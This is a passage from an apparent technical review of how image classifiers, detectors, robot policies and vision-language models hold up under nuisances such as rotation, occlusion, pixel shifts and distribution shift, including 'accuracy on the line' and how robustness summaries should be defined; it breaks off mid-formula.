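Several nuisances can affect the same object, as when a mug is both tilted and half hidden. Suppose a network correctly labels every upright object of normal size, 80% of rotated objects and 70% of resized ones. If the two nuisances act independently, it should correctly label $0.8\times0.7=56\%$ of objects that are both rotated and resized. That is a loss of 44 percentage points, slightly less than the 50 points obtained by adding the separate losses.

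Abbas and Deny found that this product rule fits most of their networks well. Rotating an object around all three axes lowered accuracy by 6 to 16.5 points more than rotating it around one. When they also changed the object's size, the total loss was 24.5 points for the most robust network and 78.2 for the least robust. The best network still labelled 75% of these images correctly.

The losses in OOD-CV were larger than the product rule predicts. Unusual pose alone takes the ResNet-50 from 85.2% to 73.8%, and unusual context alone takes it to 78.7%. If the two were independent, accuracy on photographs with both would be

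$$85.2\%\times\frac{73.8}{85.2}\times\frac{78.7}{85.2}\approx 68.2\%.$$

It was 60.7%. Zhao and colleagues tested 14 pairs of nuisances for classification across the two versions of the benchmark, and in all 14, the two nuisances together reduced accuracy by more than the sum of their separate losses. With occlusion and unusual pose together, accuracy in the second version was 40.1%, whereas adding the two separate losses would give 50.7%.

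The studies may disagree because of their images. Abbas and Deny rendered the same objects in every condition, while Zhao's team used different photographs for each. A photograph that is unusual in two respects may also be hard for other reasons that nobody labelled.

More recently, *Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) found no such amplification in open-vocabulary detectors, which find whatever objects a user names in words. When images were pixelated, the detectors kept about the same share of their performance whether objects overlapped heavily or not at all. This tests only whether overlap makes pixelation more harmful, so it doesn't show that occlusion alone is harmless. Overlap between objects' boxes is also a rough measure of how much of an object is hidden. The number of objects mattered more. Detectors coped very well with one or two objects in an image and progressively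 worse as the number rose to about ten.

### Shifts of a few pixels

Even a small nuisance can change a model's answer. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) imitated a tiny turn of the camera. ImageNet classifiers normally receive a 224-by-224-pixel window cut from a slightly larger image. Shifman and Weiss moved this window by one pixel, which removed a column of pixels at one edge and added a new one at the other. They used only images in which the whole object stayed in view.

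The table shows how often the label stays the same under a random shift, and under the most damaging shift in the permitted range, for a random sample of 1,000 images. DINOv2 and open-CLIP are large networks pretrained on huge image collections.

| Network | Random shift, 1 pixel | Most damaging, 1 pixel | Random shift, 9 pixels | Most damaging, 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.5% | 86.5% | 91.6% | 69.8% |
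| open-CLIP | 94.4% | 85.4% | 90.5% | 65.3% |
| DINOv2 | 97.6% | 93.5% | 95.9% | 84.2% |

A random one-pixel shift changes 2.4% of DINOv2's predicted labels, so it can lower accuracy by at most 2.4 points and probably lowers it by much less. These changes matter most in applications such as video, where the label for a stationary mug may flicker as the camera shakes.

Shifman and Weiss report that a one-pixel shift can significantly change the representation of about 40% of images. The representation is the list of numbers that a network computes before choosing a label. They tested for a change by finding the most similar picture among about 1,300 from the same class, before and after the shift. With the most damaging shift, the closest match changed for 38% of images with DINOv2 and 43% with open-CLIP. The test is strict, because when two pictures of golf balls are almost equally close,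 a trivial change in the numbers can swap them. The 40% is not the share of images that were given wrong labels.

Special architectures only partly solve the problem. One, called AFC, gives exactly the same output when an image shifts and the pixels that leave on one side return on the other. But when a real camera moves, new pixels come into view, and under those shifts the closest match still changed for 10% of images. Shifman and Weiss propose a less demanding remedy, in which a fixed formula scores every possible window in the larger image and only the highest-scoring window goes to the network. After a small shift the same window usually scores highest again, so the network receives identical pixels. For DINOv2, this raised the share of labels that stay the same under the most damaging one-pixel shift from 93.5% to 98.7%, but lowered accuracy by 1.5 points.

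### Robot policies in 2026

A robot is more vulnerable to nuisances than a classifier, because an early mistake changes what its camera sees afterwards. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output the movements of a robot arm. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven of these models in simulation on 40 tasks from the existing LIBERO benchmark, such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door.

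Each policy made 200 ordinary attempts and 13,200 attempts with one of 22 perturbations at one of three strengths. Ten of the perturbations alter the image. The others interfere with the instruction, the robot's readings of its own position, its commands or the objects in the scene. Success rates fell from 79–97% in ordinary attempts to 39.7–62.7% across all perturbed ones. On the ten image perturbations, each policy's average success rate was between 31% and 61%.

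The table gives success rates in per cent for three of the policies at the mild, medium and strong settings, in that order. Occlusion covers 10%, 20% or 40% of the view. The camera moves by up to 5, 10 or 15 degrees and a few centimetres.

| Condition | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT | TBD-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0 | 92.5 | 95.5 |
| JPEG compression | 74.5 / 68.0 / 59.5 | 70.0 / 62.0 / 63.0 | 64.5 / 67.5 / 65.0 |
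| Camera moved | 68.5 / 46.0 / 31.5 | 58.5 / 43.0 / 29.5 | 66.5 / 62.5 / 49.5 |
| Motion blur | 65.0 / 34.5 / 0.5 | 56.0 / 26.5 / 2.0 | 65.5 / 66.5 / 64.5 |
| Occlusion | 62.0 / 45.0 / 21.5 | 41.5 / 17.5 / 7.5 | 52.0 / 42.0 / 19.0 |
| 1, 3 or 5 extra objects | 75.5 / 82.0 / 93.0 | 64.5 / 61.0 / 64.0 | 78.5 / 79.0 / 88.0 |

Occlusion was the most damaging perturbation, cutting success to a third of the ordinary rate on average across the seven policies and three strengths. At the strong setting, a black shape may hide the object the robot has to grasp, so some of these failures may be weak evidence about the policy. The policies differed more under motion blur. With strong blur, π0.5, the best policy overall, almost never succeeded, while TBD-VLA did no worse than with mild blur.

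The compression row is suspicious. The mild setting, JPEG quality 90, lowers these three policies' success by between 22 and 31 points, though most people could not tell the compressed image from the original. Success is about equally low under the mildest settings of many unrelated perturbations, and π0.5 succeeds more often with five extra objects on the table than with one. Chen and colleagues do not explain the gap at mild settings. The policies may have memorised fixed movements for fixed scenes, a worry that already appears in the title of LIBERO-PRO (2025), an earlier variant of the benchmark. Such policies might fail after any small disturbance, but then extra objects should hurt them too. Another possible explanation is an unnoticed difference between the ordinary and the perturbed runs.

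If some other difference between the ordinary and perturbed runs lowered success in the perturbed ones, the measured drop overstates the effect of every perturbation. Comparing perturbed runs with each other is safer. Success under strong occlusion is still lower than under mild compression, by 53 points for π0.5, 62.5 for OpenVLA-OFT and 45.5 for TBD-VLA.

The benchmark also includes two policies with nearly equal test scores but unequal robustness. CogACT succeeds in 94% of ordinary attempts and AVA-VLA in 95%, a difference of two attempts in 200. Under perturbation, CogACT succeeds in 58.3% and AVA-VLA in 49.7%. Only about a third of this gap comes from the image perturbations, on which CogACT scores 57.3% and AVA-VLA 51.2%. The policies differ most when the robot's readings of its own joints and hand are noisy or missing. CogACT then scores 56.8% and AVA-VLA 39.8%.

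### Vision-language models

Models that answer questions about pictures can fail in more ways than classifiers, because the question and the answer options also affect the output. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) altered images slightly and counted how often the answer to a multiple-choice question changed. Their main results are for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model that answered 61.7% of the questions correctly before any alteration. Shifting the image changed 6.2% of its answers, cropping or padding 6.5%, rescaling 7.9% and rotating 12.2%.

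Accuracy changed far less than individual answers did. In 6,986 trials with rotated images, 390 right answers became wrong and 262 wrong ones became right, so accuracy fell by 1.8 percentage points. With shifted images, accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, although about one answer in sixteen changed.

Wani and colleagues also report that at least one alteration changed the answer for 37.6% of images. That figure includes the effect of pasting in captions that recommend a particular answer, which is closer to an attack than to a structured nuisance. These captions changed 19.2% of answers, while an empty box changed only 4.3%.

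*RotBench* (2025) tested larger commercial models, including GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by asking how far a photograph had been turned. The commercial models were near-perfect on upright photographs, and several recognised more than 70% of upside-down ones. All the models struggled to tell a 90-degree turn from a 270-degree turn. The test measures whether a model can identify the rotation, so a model could fail it and still recognise rotated objects. All the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how the largest systems of 2026 handle a tilted or half-hidden object.

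### What larger models and training sets have changed

Models have improved most clearly on unusual poses. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, which lost only 14.5 points in the test by Abbas and Deny, had trained on 300 million images. The networks trained only on ImageNet's roughly one million images were among the weakest. Four networks with very large training sets did nearly as well on the CO3D frames as on usual views.

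A large training set was not enough for high accuracy on the rendered poses. A network with 66 million parameters, trained on the same 300 million images and by the same method as the 480-million-parameter Noisy Student, did no better than many networks with much smaller training sets. Networks trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures did not beat Noisy Student. Abbas and Deny think this is partly because Noisy Student's training included rotated images and the Instagram networks' did not. That training made Noisy Student very robust to rotation of the whole picture, but less robust to rotation of the object alone.

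Results for small shifts are mixed. After a random one-pixel shift, DINOv2 changes its label less than half as often as ResNet-50. Open-CLIP, which was trained on about two billion images, changes its label at least as often as ResNet-50. However, Shifman and Weiss had to obtain Open-CLIP's labels by a different method, which may explain part of the difference.

Wani and colleagues found that larger vision-language models were more accurate but no more consistent. Accuracy rose from 47% to 53% between the 4-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, but the share of images with at least one changed answer also rose, from 47% to 67%. The misleading captions explain some of that increase, since larger models were misled by them more often. The most consistent of the eight models tested answered only 33% of questions correctly, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four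 options, so its consistency has little value.

Pathak and colleagues found the opposite trend in their detectors. They measured retention, the score on degraded images divided by the score on clean ones. Retention rose with model size, with correlations of 0.68 for pixelation, 0.78 for atmospheric turbulence and 0.77 for motion blur. It also rose roughly in line with accuracy on clean images. Training set size correlated less strongly with retention, at 0.35 to 0.42 on the same images. Detectors built on similar vision networks had similar retention, whatever else differed between them.

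Their results suggest that accuracy and robustness are related, at least for blur and lost detail. Still, two models with similar scores on clean images can differ widely on degraded ones. The detectors GLIP-T and YOLO-Worldv2-X score 46.6 and 46.7 on clean images, but 26.2 and 9.6 on pixelated ones.

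## Does test accuracy predict accuracy on shifted data after all?

If models with higher test accuracy also do better on unusual images, a developer can choose the model with the highest test accuracy and skip the robustness tests. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) strongly supports this shortcut, based on 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions. Several conditions were natural shifts, collections of unmodified photographs that differ from ImageNet in how people gathered or selected them. Among 78 standard models, trained on ImageNet without any special method for robustness, test accuracy explained almost all the variation in accuracy on newly collected photographs. The share of variance explained (r²) was 1.00 after rounding for ImageNetV2, 0.95 for ObjectNet, and 0.95 and 0.83 for two sets of video frames.

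The ObjectNet result counts against the view that test accuracy hides failures on tilted mugs, because ObjectNet includes many photographs of them. Taori and colleagues also tested 86 models designed or trained for robustness, and most did no better on these photographs than a standard model with the same test accuracy would. On this evidence, the most reliable way to improve accuracy on new photographs is to improve test accuracy.

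Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the finding to other tasks and more than 3,000 models, including old methods such as nearest neighbours and logistic regression. When they plotted accuracy on new data against test accuracy, the models usually fell close to a straight line. Changing a model's settings, stopping its training early or training it on as little as 1% of the data moved it along the line but not off it. The table shows some of their results, including cases where the fit was poor.

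| Original data | New data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A new collection made in much the same way | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The test images with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst-scoring region | 0.984 |
| Rendered household objects | Renders with different light and texture | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-10 | The test images with altered brightness | 0.940 |
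| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | The test images with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

### Why accuracies might fall on a line

Miller and colleagues describe a simple setting in which a line must appear. Inputs from two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, are scattered around the centres $\mu$ and $-\mu$ respectively, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ directions. A linear classifier projects the input onto a unit vector $u$ and predicts the class from the sign of the result, so its accuracy is $\Phi(u\cdot\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

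A shift then moves the centre to $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and multiplies the scatter by $\gamma$. Substituting the new values and applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to both accuracies gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2)=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1)+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,u\cdot\Delta ,$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is test accuracy and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted data. Two unrelated directions in a space of many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so $u\cdot\Delta$ is only about $1/\sqrt d$ and the last term nearly vanishes. Every linear classifier then lies close to the same line, whatever its direction. With $\alpha/\gamma=0.7$, a model with 80% test accuracy gets about 72% on the shifted data, and one with 95% gets about 88%.

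The argument assumes that the shift is unrelated to the features the classifiers use. If the photographs change in a feature that some models rely on, such as the background, $u\cdot\Delta$ can be large and differ between models. The linear relationship can also fail when the shift changes the shape of the scatter. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by replacing ordinary Gaussian noise with noise that had the same covariance as the images, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

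### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues use a hypothetical pair of models to show that two obvious measures of robustness can disagree. Model E scores 80% on the original test and 75% on shifted data, while model F scores 90% and 76%. F ranks first by shifted accuracy, but only because it is a better classifier in general. E ranks first by the drop in accuracy, which is 5 points for E and 14 for F, even though F is still right slightly more often on the shifted data.

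Their solution is to compare each model with what its test accuracy would lead one to expect. Effective robustness is

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\beta(x)$ is now a function, the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model with test accuracy $x$. To find it, Taori and colleagues converted the accuracies of their 78 standard models to log-odds, $\operatorname{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, and fitted a straight line through them. Log-odds suit accuracies because they stretch the scale near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. Going from 90% to 95% counts almost four times as much as going from 50% to 55%. Converted back into accuracy, the fitted line is

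$$\beta(x)=\operatorname{logit}^{-1}\big(w\operatorname{logit}(x)+b\big).$$

For example, a line with $w=0.8$ and $b=-0.3$ gives $\beta(80\%)=69.2\%$ and $\beta(90\%)=81.1\%$, so E has an effective robustness of 5.8 points and F has −5.1. A different line would change these values, but E's effective robustness stays higher than F's as long as the expected accuracy rises by more than one point between 80% and 90%.

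High effective robustness doesn't guarantee that a robustness method is worth using. Relative robustness compares a model $f'$ with the model $f$ from which someone made it:

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f).$$

If engineers had produced E by applying a robustness method to F, effective robustness would have risen by almost 11 points, but $\tau$ would be −1. The method would have made the model slightly less accurate on shifted data and much less accurate on ordinary data.

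Taori and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a test that scores a model on its worst prediction among neighbouring video frames. Models trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of videos. But among the ResNet-50s, this training lowered accuracy on the worst frames by an average of 8.5 points.

### The line can lie far below perfect robustness

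All 78 standard models were less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, although people do about equally well on both. The steady trend makes the loss in accuracy predictable, but the shift is still harmful. Even Noisy Student, with its huge training set, lost 7.5 points, compared with the 8.6 that the line predicted.

We also can't locate the line from test accuracy alone. The ResNet-50 copies that D'Amour and colleagues trained, for example, were far more accurate under severe changes of brightness than under severe changes of contrast. To predict both results, someone has to test many models under each nuisance and fit a separate line for each nuisance. That means running the robustness tests that the prediction was supposed to make unnecessary. A later developer could skip those tests by using a published line for the same shift, but few factories or clinics will find one for their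 own lighting and cameras.

### Many nuisances in one average

Natural shifts usually combine several changes. ObjectNet varies rotation, viewpoint and room together, and Taori and colleagues acknowledge that the variations in such datasets have no precise definition. Overall accuracy can therefore rise while accuracy under one kind of change falls. Suppose 80% of the shifted images show objects in odd rooms and 20% show mostly hidden objects. If a newer model raises accuracy on the odd rooms from 60% to 75% but lowers it on the hidden objects from 50% to 35%, overall accuracy still rises from 58% to 67%.

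Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for hidden reversals of this kind in existing benchmarks. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which models got each shifted image right. They then used an optimisation procedure to search for a subset of images on which accuracy correlated as negatively as possible with test accuracy. They measured the final correlation on models not used in the search.

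In a collection of wildlife photographs, the correlation between test accuracy and accuracy at a new camera location was 0.89 over all 6,122 images but −0.77 over a subset of about 1,000. The subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, and the rest included centred bobcats in daylight. In chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on 55,000 of the 71,433 images. Reversals were much rarer in a benchmark that moves from photographs and paintings to sketches, where the largest clear one covered only 250 of 3,929 images.

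These subsets come from a search for negative correlations, so we can't infer from their size how often a user would meet such images. Random subsets still showed the positive trend, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost no trend, which suggests that the search found more than difficult images. Wrong labels could still explain some of the negative correlation, since a better model will more often recognise what is in a mislabelled picture and be marked wrong.

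It is also hard to say what the selected images have in common. Salaudeen and colleagues asked vision and language models to describe the difference, but the descriptions were inconsistent. The X-ray subset had a slightly higher share of patients with one group of lung-lining conditions (68%, compared with 61% overall). The experiment is good evidence that pooling can hide images on which models with better test scores do worse, but weaker evidence that occlusion or any other single nuisance reverses the ranking. The *ImageNet-X* results are evidence against such a reversal, since models with similar overall accuracy also had similar accuracy on each labelled factor.

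### Models with different training data

The line also depends on which models are on it. Taori and colleagues found that cutting the number of ImageNet training images or classes made no difference to effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Training on other, larger collections sometimes helped. One network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the line, while another trained on 300 million images from a Google collection was 0.23 points below it.

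Much larger gains appeared with models in the style of CLIP, which learn from captioned pictures and can label ImageNet's classes without training on ImageNet. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that part of this success depends on the choice of "ordinary" test set. They compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted data. The YFCC models looked more robust when the comparison started from ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when it started from accuracy on held-out YFCC pictures. This happens because a model tends to score low on a test set unlike its training data, which makes its accuracy elsewhere look high by comparison.

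Shi and colleagues therefore predicted shifted accuracy from both test scores at once:

$$\beta(x,y)=\operatorname{logit}^{-1}\big(w_x\operatorname{logit}(x)+w_y\operatorname{logit}(y)+b\big),$$

where $x$ and $y$ are now the accuracies on the two ordinary test sets. For a comparison between ImageNet and LAION, another large collection of captioned pictures, this changed the results dramatically. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 21.6% of the variance, and the two scores together explained 98.2%. The LAION models' average effective robustness over four shifted datasets fell from 5.96 points to zero.

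The LAION models were among those used to fit the formula, which makes a result near zero easier to obtain. Shi and colleagues ran a better check on models they downloaded afterwards and left out of the fit. Among these, OpenCLIP models trained on LAION saw their average effective robustness fall from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R. Differences in training data therefore explain most of the apparent advantage, but perhaps not all.

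A user who needs to recognise mugs in paintings may not care about the explanation. The LAION models are much better at the task than you would expect from their ImageNet scores, and a developer who ranked candidate models by ImageNet accuracy could choose the wrong one. The correction with two test sets also requires a sample from each model's training distribution, which outsiders can't obtain when a company keeps its training data private.

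Training methods can also raise a model's accuracy on particular shifts above what its test accuracy predicts. Taori and colleagues report that combining DeepAugment and AugMix, two ways of distorting training images, gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R without extra data. Their general finding that robustness methods bring little benefit therefore holds better for the recollected photographs and video frames than for renditions. They also found that robustness to artificial corruptions was a poor predictor of robustness on ImageNetV2.

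### When better test scores go with worse results

Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, is the clearest exception in the study by Miller and colleagues. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals had anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% accuracy on a new hospital. Most of the shift comes from differences in how hospitals stain and photograph tissue.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) examined the same data more closely in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They retrained only the last layer of each of ten pretrained networks, for one to ten passes through the training data. For nearly all ten networks, longer training slightly raised accuracy on the familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new one. When they plotted all ten networks together, using only the models trained for the full ten passes, the reversal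 disappeared and the points formed a vertical band, as in an earlier study by Wenzel and colleagues that had found no reversals.

The range of test accuracies in this experiment was narrow, and the pattern became obvious only when Teney and colleagues added models trained to rely on different features from one another. In some regions of their plots the two accuracies rise together, but they found reversals of varying strength in four of five further datasets, using standard architectures and well-known training methods. In such cases, a developer who stops training when test accuracy peaks would discard the version that works best in a new hospital.

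An image background can produce this reversal. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model trained on images of cows mostly on grass and camels mostly on sand, which learns to call any animal on grass a cow. Relying on the background raises accuracy on both the test set and a newly collected set in which cows still stand on grass, so the models stay on the line. If the new set shows camels on grass, the models that rely most on the background lose the most accuracy.

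Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, use this to criticise the benchmarks. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on unstable cues, and show that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed the line, so they conclude that these datasets are badly designed for testing whether models rely on such cues. They recommend looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that break the usual link between a cue and the label.

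This criticism weakens the inference from "the line holds on our benchmarks" to "models don't suffer from relying on backgrounds", but it doesn't show that harmful reversals are common in use. A benchmark in which cows still stand on grass may be a realistic sample of farm photographs even if it is a poor test of reliance on grass. Whether a developer should worry depends on how likely the model is to be given photographs of camels on grass.

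Noise in the data can have a similar effect. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data and irrelevant input features together can be enough to make the correlation negative. They also proved when this combination causes a linear classifier to make large errors on shifted data.

### Ranking models by test accuracy

Test accuracy is a fair guide to which of two models will do better on new photographs if both trained on the same data, the new photographs were collected in much the same way, and the test scores are far enough apart. How far apart they must be depends on how tightly the models follow the line. Let $g$ be the lead that the line predicts for one model over another on shifted data, and $s$ the standard deviation of effective robustness among comparable models. If deviations from the line are independent and roughly normal, the chance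 that the predicted leader really is ahead is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{s\sqrt2}\right).$$

For the 36 models that Shi and colleagues trained on ImageNet and compared with YFCC models, $s$ was 0.46 points on ImageNetV2 and 4.23 on ObjectNet. A predicted lead of one point therefore has a 94% chance of being real on ImageNetV2 but only 57% on ObjectNet, where a lead must be about ten points to have a 95% chance. Some of the models were trained with captions in the style of CLIP, so the spread among ordinary classifiers may be smaller.

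The high r² for ObjectNet is compatible with this uncertainty because the models in such studies range from AlexNet (2012) to far more accurate networks, and test accuracy easily separates the two ends of that range. A developer is more likely to be choosing among a few recent models whose test accuracies differ by a point or two, and deviations from the fitted line can then decide their ranking on shifted data.

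Test accuracy is a poor guide when the candidate models have different training data, when the new setting breaks a link between background and label, or when one nuisance matters much more than the rest. A developer with unlabelled pictures from the new setting can at least check for warning signs. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes how to use the share of images on which two models give the same answer. Shi and colleagues explain that this agreement can indicate, without labels, whether accuracy in the new setting will follow a linear relationship with test accuracy.

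## What should a robustness summary satisfy?

When test accuracy is a poor guide, a developer has to test the candidate models under the nuisances directly, which produces many numbers. ImageNet-C alone gives 75 accuracies per model, and it doesn't include object rotation or occlusion. A model's robustness profile is the table of its results by nuisance and severity. Few people will compare ten such tables cell by cell, so developers compute a robustness summary, which is one number or a few that represent the whole profile.

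A buyer comparing models wants a robustness summary to show which one will give more correct answers. A warehouse manager with a single model wants to know whether it is good enough for their warehouse. An engineer repairing a model wants to know which nuisance causes its errors. The requirements below follow from these uses.

### What the summary should measure

If a model classifies more images correctly under a nuisance, and does no worse anywhere else, its score should rise. Consistency breaks this rule. Suppose a model calls a mug "bucket" both upright and tilted, and an update corrects its answer only for the tilted mug. Accuracy under rotation goes up, but consistency goes down because the two answers now differ.

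The summary should also let a reader separate the effect of the nuisance from the model's general accuracy. A model that scores 60% in fog could score 90% in clear weather, or only 62%. The 90% model probably needs foggy training images, while the 62% model needs to become a better classifier in general.

Results on ordinary images alone can miss a nuisance's effect altogether. Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (*Counterfactual Marginalisation*, 2026) studied classifiers that look for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, treating the patient's age and sex as nuisances. They used an image generator to redraw each X-ray in 16 versions, one for each combination of two sexes and eight ages. They then biased a classifier by adding a constant to its log-odds of disease for women. The table shows the average loss, which is higher when the classifier gives the correct answer a lower probability.

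| Constant added for women | Original images | Redrawn images, average | Redrawn images, worst version of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.444 | 0.594 | 1.852 |
| 0.5 | 0.445 | 0.724 | 1.845 |
| 1 | 0.443 | 0.771 | 1.962 |
| 2 | 0.502 | 0.919 | 1.997 |

On the original images, the loss barely changes until the constant reaches 2, while the average over redrawn images rises at every step. Even the unbiased classifier does worse on the redrawn images, and flaws in the generator may explain part of that. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore recommend using their scores alongside tests on real data from elsewhere.

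### Frequency, severity and rare failures

A robustness score is useful only if it comes with the nuisance distribution and severity range used to compute it. Suppose a model correctly labels 95% of objects tilted by up to 15 degrees either way and 50% of objects tilted further. Its accuracy under rotation is 95% if the tester draws angles uniformly from the narrow range and 54% if they draw uniformly from the full circle.

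It is common to average accuracy over all the corruptions in a benchmark, which treats them as equally frequent. But nobody can be certain how often these corruptions occur in the real world, as *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) points out. Ibrahim's team instead make the distribution an explicit choice. It can follow the test set, weight every group equally or match an outside population.

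To account for severity, Dünkel and colleagues record each image's failure point, the lowest strength of a nuisance at which the classifier gets that image wrong. Plotting the share of images that have failed at or below each strength lets a user who expects only light snow read the relevant part of the curve. This share can be larger than the error rate at the same strength, because a classifier may get an image wrong in light snow and right again in heavier snow.

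A summary should also reveal any condition in which the model almost always fails, even if that condition is rare. An average over nuisances can hide such a condition, just as test accuracy can. For example, the robot policy π0.5 had the best average but almost never succeeded under strong motion blur, so its average would mislead anyone whose robot's camera shakes.

### Predicting performance in use

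Higher scores should go with higher accuracy in the conditions where people will use the model. A tester can check this by computing the score on one set of images and comparing it with accuracy on others. The check has to include the kinds of models a buyer would compare.

Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, tested whether a score that needs no labels can track accuracy. They rotated images by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and compared each model's predictions before and after. Their score, effective invariance, is

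$$\mathrm{EI}=\begin{cases}\sqrt{\hat p\,\hat p_t} & \text{if both predicted labels agree,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\hat p$ and $\hat p_t$ are the model's confidence in its answer before and after rotation. Across 150 ImageNet models, the correlation between this score and accuracy was between 0.91 and 0.93 on each of four test sets. Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far two lists of class probabilities differ, had a strong correlation with accuracy on only one of the four. Its weakness is that two nearly flat lists look alike even when the model is unsure both times and changes its label.

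These correlations concern accuracy on the images before Deng's team rotated them, so they don't show that effective invariance predicts accuracy on rotated objects. They also cover only models trained to be accurate. A model that gives every image the same label with full confidence would get the maximum effective invariance score of 1.

### What kind of number it should be

The summary's scale should have fixed endpoints that readers understand. Accuracy, for example, is the percentage of images classified correctly, so it runs from 0 to 100%. The loss in the table above has no upper limit, so a value of 0.771 means little without other values for comparison.

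A tester should also be able to estimate the score from a limited number of images and state the error. This is easy for an average over random draws. It is much harder for a worst case over a continuous range of angles, because the model might fail at an angle between those tested. Testing more angles can only reveal more failures, so any error from untested angles makes the estimate too optimistic.

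Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, argue that robustness should be defined by the model and the classification problem, independently of any search algorithm. On their account, the success rate of a particular attack program only approximates a robustness measure, because the program may find no failures either when the model is robust or when the program searches badly.

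Applying a nuisance to every test image can make an average much more precise. Ibrahim and colleagues derive this for estimates of a model's average prediction in a subgroup. If the subgroup contains $n_z$ of $n$ test images, the variance of the ordinary estimate is $\sigma^2/n_z$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the predictions within the subgroup. Redrawing all $n$ images as members of the subgroup gives a variance of at most

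$$\frac{\sigma^2+\sigma_{\mathrm{gen}}^2}{n},$$

where $\sigma_{\mathrm{gen}}^2$ is the noise that the generator adds. For a subgroup of 200 images in 10,000, a faithful generator with little noise cuts the variance by a factor of about 50. If the generator draws the subgroup wrongly, the resulting bias remains however many images the tester uses.

Finally, the score should depend only on the model's answers and the stated test conditions. A summary that divides each error by the error of some older reference model breaks this rule, since a different reference could change the ranking. *BRUCE* (2026), a benchmark of scientific reasoning for vision-language models, breaks it less obviously. Its index averages four measures of degradation, one of which is the change in calibration (how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy), but leaves that one out for models that don't report confidence.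 If the other three are each 0.30 and the change in calibration is 0.02, the index is 0.30 without confidence values and 0.23 with them, so a company could improve its model's score just by releasing them.

### Published lists of requirements

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, start from a different problem. A vision foundation model turns an image into an embedding, a long list of numbers that other programs use for tasks such as classification or estimating depth. Its makers don't know all those tasks in advance, so they can't simply count correct answers. Liu's team instead measure how far the embedding $e(x)$ moves when someone edits the image, on a scale where 0 is best. They scale every embedding to length 1 and require five properties:

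- Bounded domain: the value lies between 0 and 1.
- Monotonicity: a wider range of perturbations never lowers the value.
- Best robustness: the value is 0 if no perturbation changes the embedding.
- Worst robustness: the value is 1 if the embeddings for some set of perturbations add up to zero, which happens when they spread evenly around the sphere.
- Rotational invariance: rotating all the embeddings together leaves the value unchanged, since the choice of axes has no meaning.

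The measure $(1-\cos)/2$, where $\cos$ is the smallest cosine similarity between any two embeddings of the edited image, fails the worst-robustness property. Three embeddings spaced 120 degrees apart on a circle add up to zero, but the cosine between any two is −0.5, so the measure is 0.75 instead of 1. Half the largest Euclidean distance between embeddings also fails, because it is the square root of this measure.

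Liu and colleagues propose DivergenceRadius, the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings:

$$R(x)=\min\big\{r:\ \text{some centre } c \text{ has } \|e(T_\theta(x))-c\|\le r \text{ for every } \theta\in\Theta\big\},$$

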